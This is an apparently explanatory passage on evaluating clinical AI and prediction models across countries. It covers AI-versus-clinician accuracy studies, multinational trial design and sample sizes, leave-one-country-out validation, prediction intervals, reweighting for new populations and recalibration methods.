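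### AI against clinicians in 171 studies

Chen and colleagues made the broadest comparison of AI with unaided clinicians. They found 510 studies, published up to January 2024, of systems that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. Only 171 of these, with 209,772 patients, reported enough about both accuracy and patients to be included.

| Studies | AI accuracy | Clinician accuracy | P value |
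|---|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% | below .001 |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% | .45 |
| High- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | below .001 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | .48 |

In the first two rows, the clinicians were about equally accurate in both settings, while AI was 8.8 points less accurate outside the place where it was developed. If the cases elsewhere had simply been harder, the clinicians should have done worse too. Judging by the P values, the change from AI being 5.6 points ahead to 2.2 points behind is probably too large to be chance. This is reasonably good evidence that AI's lead shrinks outside the place of development. But the rows compare different systems doing different tasks, so they do not show how much accuracy any one system loses when it moves, and "elsewhere" includes other cities in the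 same country.

The data from Chen and colleagues do not establish that AI matches clinicians in underrepresented groups, although they describe the result as parity. The P value of .45 means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and the 95% confidence interval calculated from it runs from roughly 8 points worse than clinicians to 4 points better. A hospital could reasonably accept a system that was slightly worse than its doctors, but might well reject one that was wrong in 8 more patients per 100. To show that AI is about as good as clinicians, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a shortfall is acceptable and collect enough data to exclude anything larger, as the Swedish team did for cancers between screening rounds.

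The uncertainty is greatest for poorer countries. Of the 164 studies with a known location, about eight (4.9%) came from lower-middle-income countries and none came from low-income countries. In the lower-middle-income countries, AI was 5.5 points less accurate than clinicians. If all eight studies contributed to that comparison, the interval runs from roughly 23 points worse to 12 points better, which is too wide to show whether AI or clinicians were more accurate.

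In the comparison by race, AI beat clinicians for White and Asian patients (82.0% versus 78.1%) but not for Black and multiracial patients (79.7% versus 79.2%). Where a study did not report race, the researchers inferred it from the country by matching World Health Organization regions to American census categories. A British study could therefore count as entirely White even if many of its patients were Black or South Asian. Some of the apparent difference between races may be a difference between countries, and the figures cannot show how AI performs for minorities within a country.

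Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is also a poor guide to benefit. In the clinics with 5% prevalence, a system that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate and find no cases. The review also compared AI with clinicians, not clinicians with and without AI, so its results cannot provide the first step of the chain. A system less accurate than a doctor can still help if it catches cases the doctor misses.

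### Where no specialist is available

The strongest argument for using an imperfect system abroad is that many patients there have no specialist. Chen and colleagues argue that a tool as accurate as a competent clinician would be valuable in places with few specialists and long delays, even if it no longer outperforms clinicians. If nobody in a district can currently recognise the disease in the earlier example, a system with 70% sensitivity would find 35 of the 50 cases per 1,000 people, far more than the 12.5 needed to match Clinic A's gain. Waiting for a better system, or for a trial in every country, would leave those patients undiagnosed.

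The same shortage weakens the argument. If the system's specificity is 90%, it will also flag 95 healthy people per 1,000, and someone has to examine all 130 people it flags. Without a specialist or a confirmatory test, staff must either treat all 130, including the 95 who do not need it, or send them all to a distant hospital. A wrong "no disease" result may also reassure a patient who would otherwise have sought care, and nobody on site could recognise the mistake. The 70% figure may also come from a study in another country.

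Chen and colleagues caution that doctors in poorly equipped hospitals may be overworked or lack training, so a system that matches them may only match poor care. They recommend judging the system against a fixed standard of safety. In their data, however, clinicians in studies from lower-middle-income countries were right 82.2% of the time, more often than those in richer countries. Those studies probably took place in leading hospitals, which are the least likely to lack a specialist, so they offer little guidance for clinics without one.

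How much patients benefit from an AI flag depends on the care that follows. Tuberculosis screening is a favourable case, because a laboratory can confirm the disease and no radiologist needs to be present. In Nigeria, by contrast, a woman flagged by the stethoscope needs a heart ultrasound, which few clinics can offer. The Nigerian study proposes pairing the stethoscope with a portable ultrasound device that uses AI to guide staff without specialist training, and having a cardiologist read the images remotely. This would provide the missing scan, but the combination would need its own trial.

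Money spent on AI also can't be spent on other care. Clinic A finds 30 cases without AI and treats 12 of them. Adding AI raises the number treated to 17. If the clinic instead spent the money on transport, free tests and medicines, and this doubled the share of diagnosed patients who reach treatment from 40% to 80%, it would treat 24 without AI. Doing both would raise the number to 34.

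## Designing a study that can compare countries

Most of the evidence comes from studies that tested one system in one country, so readers have to compare results across countries themselves. A study designed to compare countries would test the same system under the same protocol in each one. Few clinical AI studies have done this, and much of the method therefore comes from drug trials and from research on evaluating prediction models.

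### Why separate national trials are not enough

In the colonoscopy trials described earlier, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 31% in mainland China and by 8% in the United States. But Chinese trials mostly test systems built in China, such as those from Wuhan University and Wision AI, while trials elsewhere mostly test other products. The trials also differed in which patients they enrolled and how experienced the doctors were. If each product is tested in only one country, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the product from that of the country.

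Testing the same products in every country solves this problem. Suppose researchers test two systems in two places and find these gains in adenoma detection, in percentage points (the figures are invented):

| | Hospitals in China | Hospitals in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese product | 8 | 5 |
| European product | 7 | 4 |

If two countries each tested a local product and found gains of 8 and 4 points, the gap could come from the country, the product or both. Testing both products in both countries would give four results, which in this example let researchers attribute 3 points of the gap to the country and 1 to the product.

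Repeating the same protocol in a separate trial helps, but drug regulators do not treat the two trials as a single study. The Japanese Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Basic principles on Global Clinical Trials* (2007) addresses companies that run a global trial without Japan and then a smaller Japanese trial with an identical protocol. If the company analyses the two separately, the ministry generally regards them as separate trials and expects the Japanese one to enrol enough patients for its own statistical analysis. AI adds a further problem, because the developer may have updated the software between the trials.

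Even in a single trial, random assignment makes the comparison between AI and usual care fair only within each country. Patients are not assigned to countries at random, so a difference in benefit between countries can come from anything else that differs between them. The European Medicines Agency's E17 guideline therefore advises companies to identify, before the trial starts, the factors that might change a treatment's effect, and to record them during the trial. It gives the example of a drug that works better in severe disease. If patients in one region are more severely ill, the drug will seem to work better there, even though equally ill patients benefit equally everywhere. For an AI system, the factors to record would include disease stage, symptoms, type of hospital, scanner model, the clinician's experience and whether a confirmatory test was available.

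### Choosing patients and hospitals

The protocol should describe the target population in each country precisely enough for someone else to find the same kind of patients, for example "adults who attend a district clinic in Uganda with a cough lasting two weeks or more" rather than "African patients". Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, add that the data should match the target population in case mix, how common the outcome is, and how and when staff measure the model's inputs.

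People of the same ancestry who live elsewhere cannot stand in for a country's own patients. In its *Amendment to “Basic Principles on Global Clinical Trials (Reference Cases)”* (2021), Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare generally accepts data from Japanese people living abroad on how the body absorbs and clears a drug. But to judge whether the drug works, it wants data from patients treated in Japan, because diagnosis and standard treatment differ between countries. This argument applies at least as strongly to AI systems.

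Hospitals that already do research are the easiest to recruit, and most of them are teaching hospitals. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% in district clinics, which see 70% of a country's target patients; 88% in provincial hospitals, which see 25%; and 92% in teaching hospitals, which see 5%. Its national sensitivity is about 83%, but a study in teaching hospitals would report 92%. If another country's study used district clinics, the system would appear 12 percentage points less sensitive there, even if its sensitivity at each level were the same in both countries.

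To avoid this, researchers can list the facilities where health services would use the system, group them by type and region, and draw some at random from each group. Some of the chosen clinics will lack equipment or staff for research. The European Medicines Agency suggests giving such sites extra support, but warns that reducing differences between sites may limit how far the results apply elsewhere. In the Nigerian heart trial, for example, the researchers supplied tablets and guaranteed an ultrasound to every woman in the screening group. Researchers can limit the problem by paying for whatever they need to establish the true diagnosis and leaving the clinic's scanners, internet connection and follow-up as they are.

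In a trial of benefit, the comparison group also needs to be chosen carefully. Under the European guideline, the comparison treatment should in principle be the same in all regions, though local standard care is allowed. In a trial of AI, identical care in every country would remove one of the main reasons the benefit varies. It is more informative to compare AI with each country's usual care and to measure that care, including how many cases staff find without AI and how many diagnosed patients reach treatment.

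### Using one reference standard

If doctors in each country use their own diagnostic criteria, researchers cannot tell whether a difference in results between countries comes from the model or from the criteria. The European Medicines Agency recommends uniform diagnostic criteria, a central laboratory or central reading of images, and a single committee to assess outcomes that need judgement. If several laboratories take part, they should check their methods against each other before testing patients' samples.

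For an imaging system, one panel of specialists could read images from every country without knowing where each came from or what the AI reported. The researchers should also record the local diagnosis, because it determines whether the patient receives treatment. If the model's results match the panel's equally often in two countries but match local diagnoses less often in one of them, doctors there probably define the disease differently.

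Some outcomes are hard to standardise. The European guideline lists hospital admission, pain scales and quality of life as outcomes that people may understand or measure differently across regions. Fewer admissions might mean healthier patients in one country and full beds in another. Death is unambiguous, but some countries record it less reliably than others. In the Nigerian trial, the team had to learn of deaths from relatives.

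### Deciding what counts as a meaningful difference

Sensitivity will never be exactly equal in two countries, so researchers need to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter. The European Medicines Agency defines consistency between regions as a lack of clinically relevant differences, and leaves trial planners to decide what is relevant. One way to decide is to count the additional patients who would be missed. If sensitivity is 5 points lower in one country, a screening programme there will miss one more patient per 1,000 people screened at 2% prevalence, and five more at 10%.

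The protocol also has to specify whether effects will be compared in absolute or relative terms. In the colonoscopy trials, the gains in mainland China and Europe were similar in percentage points (8 and 6) but not in relative terms (31% and 14%). Researchers who choose the scale after seeing the results can describe the same data as consistent or inconsistent across regions.

Once the limit is fixed, the study should compare it with the confidence interval for the gap, not just the gap. Suppose the limit is 5 points, and a system finds 90% of 139 ill patients in one country and 88% of 139 in another. The gap is 2 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points in favour of the second country to 9 points in favour of the first. Because the interval extends past the limit, the study was too small to tell whether the true gap is within 5 points.

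### How many patients each country needs

The number of ill patients needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, this gives 138.3, which rounds up to 139 patients with the disease. To find them among people attending a clinic, researchers would have to enroll about 1,390 people at 10% prevalence and 6,950 at 2%.

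Comparing performance in two countries takes more patients than measuring it in one. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, distinguish between a sample large enough for a precise estimate and one large enough to detect a difference from a target value. The table gives sample sizes for both purposes. The last three rows use standard formulas and assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

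| Aim | Ill patients per country | People enrolled per country, 2% prevalence | People enrolled per country, 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points | 139 | 6,950 | 1,390 |
| Detect a drop from 90% to 80% | 197 | 9,850 | 1,970 |
| Show that sensitivity is less than 5 points lower, if it is truly 90% in both | 566 | 28,300 | 5,660 |
| Detect a drop from 90% to 85% | 683 | 34,150 | 6,830 |

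A study with 139 ill patients in each country would therefore have only about a 24% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. It would have about a 65% chance of detecting a drop to 80%, which would double the number of ill patients missed.

These figures assume that every patient provides independent information. Patients at the same hospital share scanners, staff and referral routes, so each additional patient there adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ill patients per hospital and ρ measures how alike patients in the same hospital are. With ρ at 0.05, the required sample rises from 139 patients to about 230 if each hospital supplies 14, and to about 620 if each supplies 70. Seventeen hospitals supplying 14 patients each would provide about as much information as nine supplying 70 each,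 with just over a third of the patients.

Testing everyone for the disease is often the largest cost. In the example with 2% prevalence, a system with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 806 of the 6,950 people. Testing all of those and a random fifth of the rest would cut the number of tests from 6,950 to about 2,035. But the researchers would expect to find only about three ill people among the unflagged ones they tested, each representing five. If they found one, they would estimate the sensitivity at 96%, and if they found six, at 81%. Testing fewer people would therefore make the estimate of sensitivity, which the study was set up to measure, less precise.

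A common rule of thumb for risk models is at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. To show the problem with small samples, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 Covid-19 patients, of a model whose predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100% between studies. Two countries with samples of that size could appear to need different recalibration even if the model was perfect in both. Riley and colleagues recommend calculating a sample size separately for each measure and using the largest. For a model that predicts back pain on a scale from 0 to 100, the four calculations gave sample sizes from 184 to 886 patients.

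Researchers must also divide the total sample between countries. Enrolling in proportion to population and disease is fastest, but a large country can then dominate the result and a small one may supply too few patients to analyse. Equal numbers give the best chance of detecting a difference between countries for a given total, but recruitment is slow where the disease is rare. The European Medicines Agency recommends a balance between the two. It advises against requiring a statistically significant result in every region, which could make the trial impossibly large, and against setting an arbitrary minimum number per region. In a study of diagnostic accuracy, it makes sense to balance the number of ill patients across countries, because a country with many healthy participants and few ill ones provides almost no information about sensitivity.

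### Leave-one-country-out validation

Researchers who have data from many countries can use leave-one-country-out validation, as in the stroke example earlier. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to childhood anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood. The study used household surveys of 68,856 children aged 6 to 59 months in 16 countries, ten of them in sub-Saharan Africa and the rest in Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East, the Caucasus and Central Asia. The models predicted anaemia from information such as the child's age, height and recent illnesses, the mother's education, and the household's wealth and altitude.

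The surveys avoid two of the problems described above because they sample households across each country rather than relying on teaching hospitals, and they use the same questionnaire and altitude-adjusted haemoglobin threshold everywhere. But they took place between 2008 and 2024, so a difference between Bolivia (2008) and Malawi (2024) may be due to the year as much as the country.

Brima and colleagues compared logistic regression, which adds up the effect of each input, with two models built from decision trees and with TabPFN. TabPFN is a general model for tabular data, pretrained on artificial datasets, that makes predictions by comparing new cases with labelled examples, without further training. The AUROC in the left-out country was mostly between 0.58 and 0.69, and for most models it was lowest in Ghana and Liberia.

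| Country | TabPFN, local data | TabPFN, the other 15 countries' data | Logistic regression, the other 15 countries' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 0.730 | 0.690 | 0.678 |
| Armenia | 0.757 | 0.650 | 0.634 |
| Ghana | 0.680 | 0.593 | 0.668 |
| Liberia | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.594 |
| Bolivia | 0.712 | 0.638 | 0.495 |

The low scores in Ghana and Liberia have different explanations. In Liberia, TabPFN did nearly as badly with local data, so the inputs probably contain little information about which Liberian children have anaemia. Brima and colleagues suggest that malaria and inherited blood disorders cause much of the disease there, and the surveys' inputs included neither. In Ghana, TabPFN lost 0.087 when it used foreign data, while logistic regression lost almost nothing (0.674 with local data). Ghana was therefore hard to predict from foreign data only for some types of model. Someone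 who saw only the scores from models that used no local data would probably treat the two countries alike.

The reverse happened in Bolivia, where logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.677 with local data and 0.495, no better than chance, with foreign data. The other three models stayed between 0.638 and 0.658. Every Bolivian record lacked at least one input, which the researchers filled in with a typical value. Much of the country is also at high altitude, where a straight-line effect learned mostly in countries at lower altitude could give wrong predictions. The study does not establish which of these was responsible.

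Averaged over 16 countries, TabPFN's AUROC was 0.69 with local data and 0.63 with data from the other 15. It did better with local data in every country, even though the foreign data came from many more children. The study did not determine how many local children a local model needs to outperform a foreign one. Its small-sample test used 1% to 20% of each country's children, without adding foreign data. With fewer than about 200 local children, TabPFN had a higher AUROC than the other models. At the smallest sample sizes, its lead over logistic regression was 0.10 to 0.15 in Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and Gambia. The differences largely disappeared with more data.

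Training on one country at a time gave less accurate and more variable results. For most pairs of countries, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.72. Models trained in Ghana, Guatemala or Haiti transferred relatively well, while those trained in Armenia or Jordan did badly in most other countries, with some AUROCs as low as 0.40. A model with an AUROC of 0.40 ranks children worse than chance, so some of the patterns it learned must be reversed in the new country. Transfer also differed by direction, so a good result for a Ghanaian model in Armenia would not show that an Armenian model works in Ghana.

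The anaemia study measured calibration only with local data, so it cannot show whether predicted risks match observed rates in a country outside the model's training data. Calibration is usually the first thing to fail in a new country.

Researchers can also leave out one hospital at a time within a single country, but this tests much less. In *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication*, Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil (2025) used spinal fluid proteins from 3,051 participants at 43 American research centres to predict when people with mild memory problems would develop dementia. The concordance index stayed above 0.90 at every left-out centre, but was 0.83 for the model overall, so the two figures probably come from different sets of patients. The centres used several laboratory methods over four decades, so the test covers differences in equipment. But all of them were specialist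 Alzheimer's centres in one health system, and participants averaged 15 years of education. The result is a poor guide to how the model would perform in a general hospital in Brazil, where patients might arrive later and have less schooling.

### Predicting performance in a country outside the study

After testing a model in several countries, researchers usually average the results. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the model's true performance differs between countries, and estimates both the average performance and the between-country variance, written τ². This variance excludes differences that arise only because each country's sample is limited. Countries with more precise results get more weight, but the weights become more equal as τ² grows.

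The average has a confidence interval, which shrinks as researchers add countries. A hospital in a new country needs a different figure, the range in which the model's performance there is likely to fall. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* gives the usual formula for this prediction interval:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of countries. Adding countries reduces SE towards zero but does not reduce τ², which reflects real differences between countries. The interval therefore never becomes narrower than the spread between countries.

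A simple version of the method, applied to TabPFN's 16 left-out results in the anaemia study, gives an average AUROC of 0.630. The results have a standard deviation of 0.030, which leaves a τ of about 0.028 after removing the variation due to sampling. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.61 to 0.65, but the prediction interval for a new country is 0.57 to 0.69. A health ministry in a seventeenth country should plan for the wider range. The prediction interval is approximate because the calculation treats the 16 results as independent, although any two of the models shared most of their training data.

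The number of countries matters a great deal. The next table changes only that number and keeps the average and spread from the anaemia study.

| Countries | Multiplier t | 95% prediction interval for a new country |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 0.21 to above 1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.53 to 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 0.57 to 0.69 |

With three countries, the interval covers almost every possible AUROC, and with two, the formula cannot produce an interval. Registered multinational AI trials include between two and three countries on average, so most can compare their own countries but provide almost no statistical evidence about others. Going from three countries to five narrows the interval far more than going from 10 to 16.

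In practice the gap between the confidence interval and the prediction interval can be much larger. Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, tested Covid-19 models on 11,338 hospital patients in India and eight African countries. Of 144 models that suited the task, the researchers could test only four, mainly because the data lacked blood tests, scans or other information that the others needed. The best of the four, developed in China, had an average AUROC of 0.84 for predicting death in hospital. The confidence interval was 0.77 to 0.89, but the prediction interval was 0.59 to 0.95, so in a similar new country the model might be excellent or only a little better than chance.

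Its predicted risks were worse. On average, 4.4 times as many patients died as the model predicted, with a prediction interval from 1.7 to 11.1. Since the whole interval is above 1, a hospital in a new country could expect the model to underestimate deaths, but could not tell by how much, and no single correction factor would suit every hospital. For another model, from Britain, the average ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.74, with a prediction interval from 0.10 to 5.70, so even the direction of the error was unpredictable.

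The formula assumes that true performance follows a normal distribution across countries, which researchers cannot check with only a handful of them. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of the t-distribution an ad hoc adjustment for uncertainty in τ². Because the AUROC cannot exceed 1, Damen and colleagues did the calculation on a transformed scale that respects that limit. The interval applies only to countries like those in the study, so results from nine countries with few intensive care beds would be a poor basis for predicting performance in Germany, and the formula does not account for this difference. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* derives the same kind of interval for groups of patients in general, so researchers can also use it for a new hospital within a country.

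### How drug trials judge whether regions agree

Drug regulators have long had to decide whether a result from a global trial holds in their own country. In 2007, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare offered two methods for deciding how many Japanese patients such a trial needs. Its 2023 notification, *Basic principles for conducting phase 1 studies in Japan*, removed one question about early safety studies from the 2007 document but left both methods in place.

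In Method 1, the company enrols enough Japanese patients to have at least an 80% chance that the effect measured in Japan will exceed a set fraction of the overall effect, generally half or more. In Method 2, it enrols enough to have at least an 80% chance that the effect will be in the same direction in every region. For a trial of a few hundred patients across three regions, the ministry estimates that about 20% of patients would have to be Japanese under Method 1 and at least 15% under Method 2.

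Both rules are practical because the company does not have to run a full-sized trial in Japan, but they are easy to pass by chance. In a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the overall effect, in which 20% of the patients are Japanese, the Japanese result will exceed half the overall effect about 78% of the time if the drug works equally well everywhere. If the drug has no effect in Japan and works as planned elsewhere, the result will still pass about 26% of the time. In its 2021 guidance, the ministry acknowledges that the Japanese group is generally too small to settle the question alone, and asks reviewers to consider how precise the Japanese estimate is and whether other outcomes show the same pattern.

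The usual alternative is an interaction test, which checks whether the effect differs between regions. The European Medicines Agency notes that such tests often have very low power. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting its average effect, its patients are split equally between two regions, and the benefit is three times as large in one region as in the other. The interaction test will detect that difference only about 37% of the time, because each region supplies half the data and the comparison combines the uncertainty of both. The chance is far smaller for a country with 5% of the patients. A trial report's finding of "no significant difference between countries" is therefore weak evidence that a system works equally well in all of them, and the report should give each country's result with its confidence interval.

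Small groups also produce large differences by chance. One remedy in the European guideline is to pull each region's estimate towards the overall average, and to pull less precise estimates further. In the anaemia study, Guatemala's own result, from 9,987 children, would get 96% of the weight in its adjusted estimate, while Armenia's, from 1,313, would get 64%. Armenia's AUROC would move from 0.650 to about 0.643. The adjustment makes estimates for small countries more stable but can hide a country that truly differs, so researchers should report both the original and adjusted figures.

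Another remedy is to group similar countries before the trial begins. The guideline's example is Canada and the United States, where medical practice is similar, and it also allows grouping people across regions, such as Hispanic people in North and South America. According to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*, grouping East Asia is reasonable when results there are consistent, but a trial may need to study China alone when they are not. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare justifies grouping Japan, China and South Korea partly by their similar genes for processing drugs, but warns that medical practice may still differ. The genetic argument has little relevance to software that reads X-rays. For an AI system, it may be better to group district clinics with portable machines in Kenya and India than to group either country's clinics with the teaching hospitals in its capital.

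## Estimating and restoring performance in a population the study left out

Even a study in 16 countries leaves out most of the world. A health service in an omitted country can still use the results to estimate how well the model would work for its own patients, which requires little or no local data on diagnoses. It can also adjust the model to suit those patients, which usually requires more of this data.

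### Measuring how different two groups of patients are

A table of ages, symptoms and disease rates shows how two groups of patients differ on each characteristic, but not how different they are overall. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose training a second model, called a membership model, to predict which group each patient came from. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the groups are almost indistinguishable, and a validation in the second group tests little more than reproducibility.

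They tried this with a model that estimates the risk of a blood clot in a leg vein, built on one group of patients and tested on three others. The last row of the table follows from the corrections they estimated for each group.

| | Development | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Hospital |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
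| Share with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUROC of the membership model | | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of the clot model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Actual risk when the model predicts 20% | 20% | 13% | 19% | 32% |

The membership model could barely distinguish group 1 from the development patients, yet the clot model overestimated risk in group 1 because clots were rarer there than among development patients with the same recorded characteristics. Group 2 was the easiest to distinguish, but its predicted risks were almost right. The AUROC of a membership model therefore shows how demanding a validation was, but it does not predict whether the clot model's risk estimates will be accurate.

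### Reweighting the study's patients

Suppose a study finds that a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 in younger patients and 0.95 in older ones, and that 30% of the ill patients were younger. The overall sensitivity is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.905. In a country where 70% of ill patients are younger, the same model would have a sensitivity of 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.845. It would miss 155 of every 1,000 ill patients instead of 95, although its sensitivity within each age group is the same.

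The 70% must be the share of young people among ill patients, not among everyone who attends the clinic. If 70% of all attenders were young but older people were four times as likely to have the disease, young people would make up only 37% of ill patients, and the sensitivity would be 0.895.

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, suggest this kind of calculation when a study has reported its results by subgroup. It becomes unworkable with many characteristics, because dividing patients by age, sex, symptoms and HIV status at once leaves almost nobody in each group. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, instead give each study patient an individual weight. With S = 1 for the study and S = 0 for the target population, the weight for a patient with characteristics x is the inverse of the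 odds of being in the study:

w(x) = Pr(S = 0 | x) / Pr(S = 1 | x)

A membership model trained only on patients' characteristics supplies these probabilities. A study patient whose characteristics give a 75% chance of belonging to the target population gets a weight of 3, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.25. The model's average squared error in the target population is then approximately:

error = Σ w(xᵢ) (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² / n

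The sum runs over the study's patients, y is 1 for those with the disease and 0 for the rest, g(x) is the predicted risk, and n is the number of patients in the sample from the target population. The calculation does not require diagnoses for that sample, so a ministry could estimate the error from routine records of who attends its clinics, if the study's researchers shared their patient-level data.

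Steingrimsson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. A model's average squared error was 22.5 in the study population and 45.8 in the target population, so the study result greatly understated the target error. The weighted estimate of the target error averaged 45.8. The method was also accurate for a model that wrongly fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, whose error was 34.5 in the study population and 66.3 in the target population. Training that model on weighted data reduced its target error from 66.3 to 58.0, but weighting made the correct model slightly worse (46.2 instead of 45.8). The simulated data met all the method's assumptions, so these results show the best it can do.

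Sensitivity is harder to estimate than squared error because it concerns only ill patients, and the target sample has no diagnoses. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives formulas that pool several studies and use them to estimate each target patient's probability of being ill. One version is "doubly robust", meaning it stays correct if either the weights or these probabilities are wrong, but not both. Researchers can use the same formulas to choose a threshold for the target population. The published rule maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which would not suit a tuberculosis programme that needs to find 90% of cases.

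### Where reweighting fails

The method assumes that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk of disease in both populations, and that every kind of patient in the target population has some chance of appearing in the study.

The second assumption fails when patients have no counterpart in the study. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) gives the example of a heart disease model built in Manchester's hospitals and then considered for general practice. People who are not ill enough to go to hospital are missing from the hospital data, so reweighting cannot account for them. In the age example, suppose 10% of the target country's ill patients are children and the study enrolled none. The model might detect anywhere from none to all of these children, so its overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.86.

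Reweighting helps little when the study included only a few patients from the under-represented group. If only 10 of the study's 1,000 ill patients had been young, each would get a weight of 70, and 70% of the estimate would depend on those 10 people. If the AI detected 8 of them, the result would be compatible with a true sensitivity in young patients of anywhere from 44% to 97%. Even in the original example, where 300 of the 1,000 ill patients were young, the reweighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 490 ill patients in the target country.

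The first assumption fails when the populations differ in something nobody measured. Steingrimsson and colleagues point out that the characteristics that have to match may go far beyond the model's inputs. Tuberculosis software reads only an X-ray, but HIV, past tuberculosis and the stage of disease all affect its accuracy. Reweighting Vietnamese patients by age and sex would therefore probably not have predicted the software's lower sensitivity in South Africa.

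Researchers cannot test for a difference they did not measure, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to change a decision. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) covers this type of check. If a programme requires a sensitivity of at least 0.80, the estimate of 0.845 meets the requirement, but it would fall to 0.80 if the true sensitivity in young patients were 0.74 instead of 0.80. Earlier disease or an older scanner could easily produce that difference.

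### Scoring how unfamiliar each patient is

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, score each patient's similarity to the development data with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. After training on the development patients, it rebuilds similar records well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error measures how much a patient differs from the development patients.

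The researchers prefer the autoencoder to a membership model for two reasons. Membership models are usually linear and can rate a patient unlike those in the development data as familiar, and each comparison with a new hospital requires the development data. The first objection applies only to linear models, and a membership model could be nonlinear. The second matters more across borders, because a developer could send the autoencoder to a hospital abroad without sending any patient records.

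Researchers tested the method on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a blood vessel. They trained a model on four hospitals at a time to predict death within 30 days, then tested it on the fifth. At four of the five hospitals, the model did worse than in its internal test. When the researchers weighted the outside patients to resemble the training patients, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of these hospitals but remained at the fourth. Differences in patients therefore seem to explain most of the loss at three hospitals but not at the fourth.

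The researchers also divided each outside hospital's patients into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Errors were much larger for the unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals. Part of this gap may come from the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, which is higher for sicker patients even when the predicted risks are correct. Correct predictions give an average score of 0.029 for patients with a 3% risk of death and 0.074 for those with an 8% risk. If unfamiliar patients died more often, their scores would have been worse even with equally accurate predictions.

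Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest withholding predictions for unfamiliar patients when there are few of them. This could work well between Dutch hospitals. In a country that the study left out, most patients might be unfamiliar, and withholding their predictions would amount to not using the model.

### Adjusting predicted risks for a new prevalence

The simplest repair requires only one local figure, the prevalence of the disease among the patients on whom staff will use the model. With π for prevalence, it multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor:

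new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

If prevalence falls from 10% to 3%, the adjustment multiplies the predicted odds by 0.28, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes 10.7%. A hospital can sometimes get the new prevalence from a disease registry or survey and make this adjustment before testing the model on its own patients.

*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) shows that the standard adjustment for prevalence is Bayes' theorem and assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. The paper argues that this assumption is often doubtful, because both measures depend on how common the various causes of a disease are. Its example uses invented figures for a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Prevalence is 10.9% in the first population and 17.6% in the second, where the true positive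 predictive value is 40.0%. Without adjustment, the estimate is 30.0%. The standard adjustment gives 42.9%, and an alternative method, which assumes that all the causes became more common together, gives 38.2%. In this example, both adjusted estimates are much closer to the true value than the unadjusted one.

The adjustment can also make predictions worse. If the disease is rarer abroad only because patients there are younger, and the model uses age, it will already predict lower risks for them. Multiplying the odds by 0.28 would count the same difference twice. A hospital can avoid this by comparing the average predicted risk with the rate it observes, which requires some local diagnoses.

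### Refitting the intercept and slope, or moving the threshold

With local diagnoses, a hospital can estimate the correction directly. The usual method fits two numbers, an intercept a and a slope b:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

Changing the intercept raises or lowers all the predicted risks together. A slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, which is the typical correction for a model that overfitted its training data. In Debray and colleagues' group 1, changing only the intercept would correct the overestimated risks. In group 3, they corrected both the intercept and the slope.

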